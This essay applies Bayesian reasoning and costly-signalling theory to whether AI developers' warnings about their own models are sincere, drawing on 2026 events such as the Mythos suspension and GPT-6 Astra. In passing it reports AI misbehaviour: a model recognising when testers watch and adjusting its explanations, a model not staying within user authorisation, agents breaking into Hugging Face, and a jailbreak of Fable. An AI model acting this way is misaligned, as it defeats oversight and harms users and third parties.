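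Some warnings about AI have to be taken on trust, while others can be checked. When Amodei told the Senate in 2023 about Anthropic's biosecurity study, he kept the details private, so the senators had reason to ask what he stood to gain. AISI published how often each model took over its simulated networks, and a reader can look for faults in that test without forming any opinion of OpenAI.

### How much is an interested party's word worth?

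An example with invented numbers shows how much a motive should lower a listener's trust. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a new model could seriously help somebody make a biological weapon. The company that built the model then warns that it could. The senator believes there is a 90 percent chance the company would give this warning if the danger were real, and a 60 percent chance if it were not, because warnings bring attention and perhaps a rule that helps the company.

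In 100 such cases, the danger is real in 20 and the company warns in 18 of them. It also warns in 48 of the 80 cases where there is no danger. Of the 66 warnings, 18 are correct, so the senator should now put the chance that the danger is real at about 27 percent.

Suppose the warning comes from an outside scientist who would give it 70 percent of the time if the danger were real and 10 percent of the time if it were not. If the danger is real in 20 of 100 such cases, the scientist gives 14 correct warnings and 8 false ones, so the senator's estimate of the probability that the danger is real should rise from 20 percent to about 64 percent.

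The company is more likely than the scientist to warn of a real danger, but its warning is much weaker evidence because it also warns so often when there is none. Still, the warning raises the probability of danger from 20 to 27 percent. "They would say that anyway" makes a warning worthless only if the company would be equally likely to give it whether or not the danger existed. OpenAI's 2024 biology trial, which reported at most mild uplift, suggests that frontier developers don't always warn of danger.

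By the same arithmetic, a company's silence is informative. If this company doesn't warn, the chance of danger falls to about 6 percent, slightly lower than the 8 percent if the scientist doesn't warn.

Two reasonable people can hear the same warning and disagree because they start from different beliefs. Someone who starts at 1 percent should rise to only about 1.5 percent after the company's warning and 7 percent after the scientist's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a general version of this view to the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford, who hold that an argument's strength depends on the listener's initial belief, the evidence, and how good the competing explanations are.

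Governments can sometimes learn the truth from people who all have a commercial interest in what they report. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) studied a decision-maker who depends on interested parties for verifiable facts. They found that one such party may be enough if the decision-maker is sophisticated and knows what that party wants. For example, an official who knows that a developer would publish a clean test result can be suspicious when no result appears. If the decision-maker is less well informed, competition between the parties doesn't generally bring out the truth, though it can help if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

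Meta and Anthropic have opposing interests on open weights, so hearing from both should help Congress, but only on facts that somebody can check. A hacking benchmark meets that condition, but a confidential list of the steps a model got right in making a pathogen meets it only if officials with clearance examine the list.

### Five explanations for the same warning

A company might warn about its own product because it wants a regulatory moat, but it might also sincerely believe the warning, want publicity (including to impress investors), want protection from liability, or hope to pre-empt harsher rules. Any of these motives could lead a chief executive to make the same speech, so we can't infer the motive from the speech alone. The table lists behaviour that could help distinguish between them.

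| Explanation | Behaviour to expect from this motive more than from the others | Behaviour that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Moat | Seeks duties that rivals can't meet, and fights exemptions for them | Backs rules that bind mainly itself |
| Sincere belief | Gives up sales that a rival will take, and goes on warning after paying for it | Warns in public but ignores the danger inside the company |
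| Publicity and investors | Times warnings to launches and share sales, and dwells on how powerful its newest model is | Reveals faults that make the product look unreliable |
| Protection from liability | Wants compliance with a rule to count as a defence in court | Accepts liability for harm |
| Pre-empting harsher rules | Backs a mild rule when a strict one looks likely, then loses interest when the threat passes | Asks for strict rules when no government is planning any |

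The moat explanation fits Amodei's 2023 testimony better than it fits the later state laws that both Anthropic and OpenAI supported. He mentioned no exemption for small developers, while the laws exempt nearly all of them. The best evidence that the warnings are sincere comes from inside the companies. Coxon said that many executives tone down their fears for the press, whereas executives seeking publicity would play them up.

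Avoiding liability is not an obvious motive for a warning, because a warning on its own can hurt a company in court. A developer that has told the Senate its model might help terrorists can hardly claim later that nobody foresaw it. The warning protects the company only if it comes with a rule that makes compliance a defence, or if it helps shift responsibility to someone else, as Philip Morris hoped to do with the FDA. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, which would have made developers answer in court, fits this motive, but Anthropic's acceptance of liability for harm that had actually occurred does not.

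The wish to pre-empt harsher rules explains Altman's reversal on licences between 2023 and 2025 well, but it explains Amodei's position less well, since he kept asking for compulsory testing while the Trump administration was trying to stop the states from regulating at all.

Sincere concern and a commercial motive can easily coexist at a frontier developer. It has thousands of employees, and the person who writes the safety report may be frightened while the person who schedules its publication is thinking about the share price.

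### What the warnings cost Anthropic

In spring 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos was too good at finding security flaws for general release. It gave access to only 11 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and JPMorgan Chase, through Project Glasswing. In June it publicly released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with stronger safeguards.

The government's order arrived on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), and barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

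Anthropic said the government had learned of a jailbreak that consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. According to the company, the method exposed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic argued that pulling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt all new releases. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, wrote that Amazon, a Glasswing partner and one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reported the jailbreak.

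Whether Anthropic's own warning caused the ban is debatable. Swanson wrote in *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, DC at Our A.I. Moment* that Anthropic had called Mythos a dangerous cyber-weapon and that the White House "believed them". The immediate trigger was the jailbreak, but officials would have been much less alarmed by a way to get Mythos-level help out of Fable if Anthropic hadn't already persuaded them that such help was dangerous.

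The US government let selected American organisations use Mythos again in late June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable's ordinary customers, who had lost access on 12 June, began to regain it on 1 July. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how much the ban cost it in sales.

The ban took away Anthropic's best products while OpenAI and the Chinese open-weight developers kept theirs, which is nearly the opposite of a moat. Swanson, of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, acknowledged that Anthropic had protested against the order, but still suggested that the company and its allies "may be getting exactly what they want", meaning rules that cement one or two leaders and block upstarts. If both Anthropic's protests and its requests for regulation count as signs of regulatory capture, it is hard to think of anything the company could do that would count against the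 theory.

The ban is weak evidence of sincerity, though, because Anthropic didn't expect it. The company called the order a misunderstanding. A loss is evidence of someone's motive only if they foresaw it and went ahead anyway.

Anthropic's behaviour after the order is more useful evidence. In the statement announcing the shutdown, the company repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in statute. Amodei kept calling for the government to have that power all summer. A company that only wanted attention would have had good reason to go quiet. But a company that expected more surprise orders would also want a statute, so this behaviour is evidence of either sincere belief or a wish for predictable rules.

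### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's caution also limited what it could sell. In June the White House asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and it complied. On 1 September, Axios reported that OpenAI would give only a small group of testers access to the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, the model it had placed at its "Critical" level. The Free Press Journal reported that the public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

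Limiting access to Astra probably reduced sales only modestly, since most subscribers don't want to break into networks. The declaration also promoted the product, because a "Critical" rating amounts to a claim that the model can do what few human experts can. If the limited access were the only evidence, a desire for publicity would explain it about as well as fear would.

Some of OpenAI's other disclosures about Astra described problems that a pure advertisement would have left out. Tom's Hardware reported that OpenAI had found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model had begun to recognise when testers were watching and to adjust its explanations. The company also presented Astra as its best-aligned model yet, with misaligned outcomes on one internal test falling from 18.8 percent to 3.4 percent.

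Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. This is the hardest of the 2026 decisions to explain as marketing, because no customer wants an assistant that goes beyond its instructions, and a newspaper broke the story, not the company. The moat explanation doesn't fit either, since shelving a model imposes no rule on anyone else.

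The decision does fit the liability explanation. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and releasing another model known to overstep its limits would have been hard to defend in court. OpenAI may also simply have feared what the model would do. In either case the reason was the model's own behaviour and had little to do with weapons, so the decision only weakly supports the warnings about terrorists.

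### What the companies gained

Attention is the easiest benefit of a warning to see, but the hardest to value. In *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (On my Om, 2026), the technology writer Om Malik argued that the name Mythos was an instruction to accept a story without checking it, and called Anthropic's manner "authority posing as confessional cosplay". This is a clever reading of the name, but AISI had published its first test of Mythos two months earlier, so readers didn't need to accept the story on trust.

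Fundraising is a more concrete benefit. TechCentral's *Anthropic vs OpenAI and the bitter battle for the future of AI* (2026) reported in June that the feud between Altman and Amodei was shaping Wall Street's biggest share listings. Investors were also asking how long the leaders would stay ahead. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models trailed the leading closed American models by just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware. A company in that position would want investors to hear that governments worry about how capable its newest model is.

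But the June order was bad news for the same investors, because it showed that the federal government could shut off a company's best product in one evening with a letter that gave no details of the concern. A frightening warning may therefore lower a company's value even if it makes its technology more valuable.

Anthropic's most lasting gain may be influence over the rules. Under the terms in Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter lifting the ban, Anthropic agreed, among other things, to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This is a duty, but it also gives Anthropic a chance to help write standards that its competitors may one day have to meet, which fits Stigler's theory of regulation. Anthropic is unlikely to have planned this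 advantage, since it got it only because the government had just banned its products, but it still benefits.

### Altman accuses Anthropic

The accusation of scaremongering now also comes from inside the industry. On the podcast *Core Memory* in spring 2026, Altman said Anthropic was selling Mythos through "fear-based marketing". He compared the company to someone who has built a bomb, is about to drop it on you, and offers you a shelter for $100 million if they pick you as a customer. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reported the remarks, following Business Insider. Altman also said some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a smaller group.

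The joke about the price was unfair, because Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos to find flaws. But free credits are also a good way to win large customers, so Altman had a point about the marketing. He conceded that some safety concerns were legitimate and that some very dangerous models would have to be released differently, though OpenAI would lean towards wider release.

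Punto Informatico's *Sam Altman accusa Anthropic* pointed out that Altman had himself signed a warning about extinction and asked Congress for regulation. This reply is a tu quoque and doesn't refute his accusation, since a person who has used fear as marketing may be well placed to recognise it. But the reply matters to anyone who has to take his word. Altman competes with Anthropic and would gain if customers thought Mythos was hype, so he would probably have made the accusation whether or not it was true.

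Five months later, OpenAI restricted Astra's hacking abilities for much the same reason Anthropic had given for Mythos. AISI's results for the two companies' models suggest that both decisions had a factual basis. Altman's accusation was also about selling a product, not about regulation, so even if he was right, it would support the publicity explanation more than the regulatory-moat one.

### Why costly acts are better evidence

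Talking requires no sacrifice, so a cynic can say whatever a sincere person would. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender will suffer a loss if they back down or break their promise. One of its case studies covers the release of language models. Anthropic delayed its first Claude model until another company released something similarly capable, giving up an early lead that a rival was free to take.

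Bearing a cost doesn't by itself show that a company's warning is sincere. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) summarises a condition the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973. Employers can use education to identify able workers only if it is sufficiently more costly for less able people that they don't get educated just to appear able. The equivalent for AI warnings is an act that a company would find worthwhile only if it cared about the danger.

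Suppose, with invented figures again, that holding back a model loses $300 million in sales and brings publicity worth $100 million. A company that cares only about money will release the model. A company that would also pay $250 million to avoid the harm will hold it back, because the publicity and the avoided harm are together worth $350 million to it. Observers can therefore tell the two companies apart by whether they release the model.

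If the main rival has to hold back its model as well, customers have nowhere better to go, and the lost sales may fall to $50 million. The publicity alone is now worth more than that, so both companies hold back, and holding back no longer distinguishes between them. Restraint under a rule that also binds competitors is therefore ambiguous evidence. For the same reason, an agreement among the leading developers to slow down, like the one suggested in Altman's 2023 post on superintelligence, would reveal less about their motives than one company slowing down alone.

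The events of June fit this pattern. Anthropic was at first the only company to lose sales, but by the end of the month OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 too. Altman wrote on X that he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers" (Outlook Business, *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, 2026). Neither company chose those restrictions, so they are poor evidence of either company's motives.

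Smaller acts that a company doesn't advertise may be more informative. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) recommends looking beyond stated commitments, whose credibility is hard to assess when the tasks are complex, to the signals that organisations give off while "just going about their business". Anthropic, for example, requires customers to let it keep their data for 30 days when they use Fable, so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and says this policy carries real costs with customers. It may also have a commercial motive, because the same records could help it catch competitors distilling the model.

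### The same test for open-weight advocates

People who play down the danger have commercial motives too, and their reassurances should be discounted in the same way. Suppose an investor in open-weight companies would call the danger small with probability 0.9 if it were small, and with probability 0.6 if it were real. The investor's reassurance should then lower the senator's estimate only from 20 percent to about 14 percent. The outside scientist's silence would lower it from 20 percent to 8 percent.

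If the investor admits that the danger is real, the senator should raise their estimate to 50 percent. For the same reason, Ng's acceptance of the cyber risk after Mythos is stronger evidence than his continued denial of the extinction risk. But AISI had already published its tests by then, so people who had read them learned less from Ng than people who hadn't.

LeCun compared Washington's June order banning the best closed models to banning the printing press, according to TechCentral.ie. Someone who only wanted to protect open models would have welcomed the order, so his reaction suggests he believes what he says about spreading knowledge. But his interests also favoured speaking up, because a government that can suspend Fable by letter could try the same with an open model.

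The argument that defenders need open models could be right even though Nvidia and the investors profit from those models. But some claims on the open-weight side are hard to reconcile. Swanson wrote that safety advocates overestimate AI's harmful abilities, and in the same article that inexpensive Chinese open-source models may nearly match Fable's hacking abilities. If he is right about the Chinese models, anyone can download something close to the model that alarmed Washington, without its safeguards or monitoring.

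Open-weight developers could also back their reassurances with actions that put their commercial interests at risk. Before releasing a model, they could pay outside testers to retrain it for harm, publish the results whatever they were, and keep the weights private if the model failed. OpenAI did a version of this retraining with gpt-oss, but used its own staff. A developer that withheld a finished model after a bad result, while its rivals kept releasing theirs, would earn a good deal of trust the next time it called a model safe.
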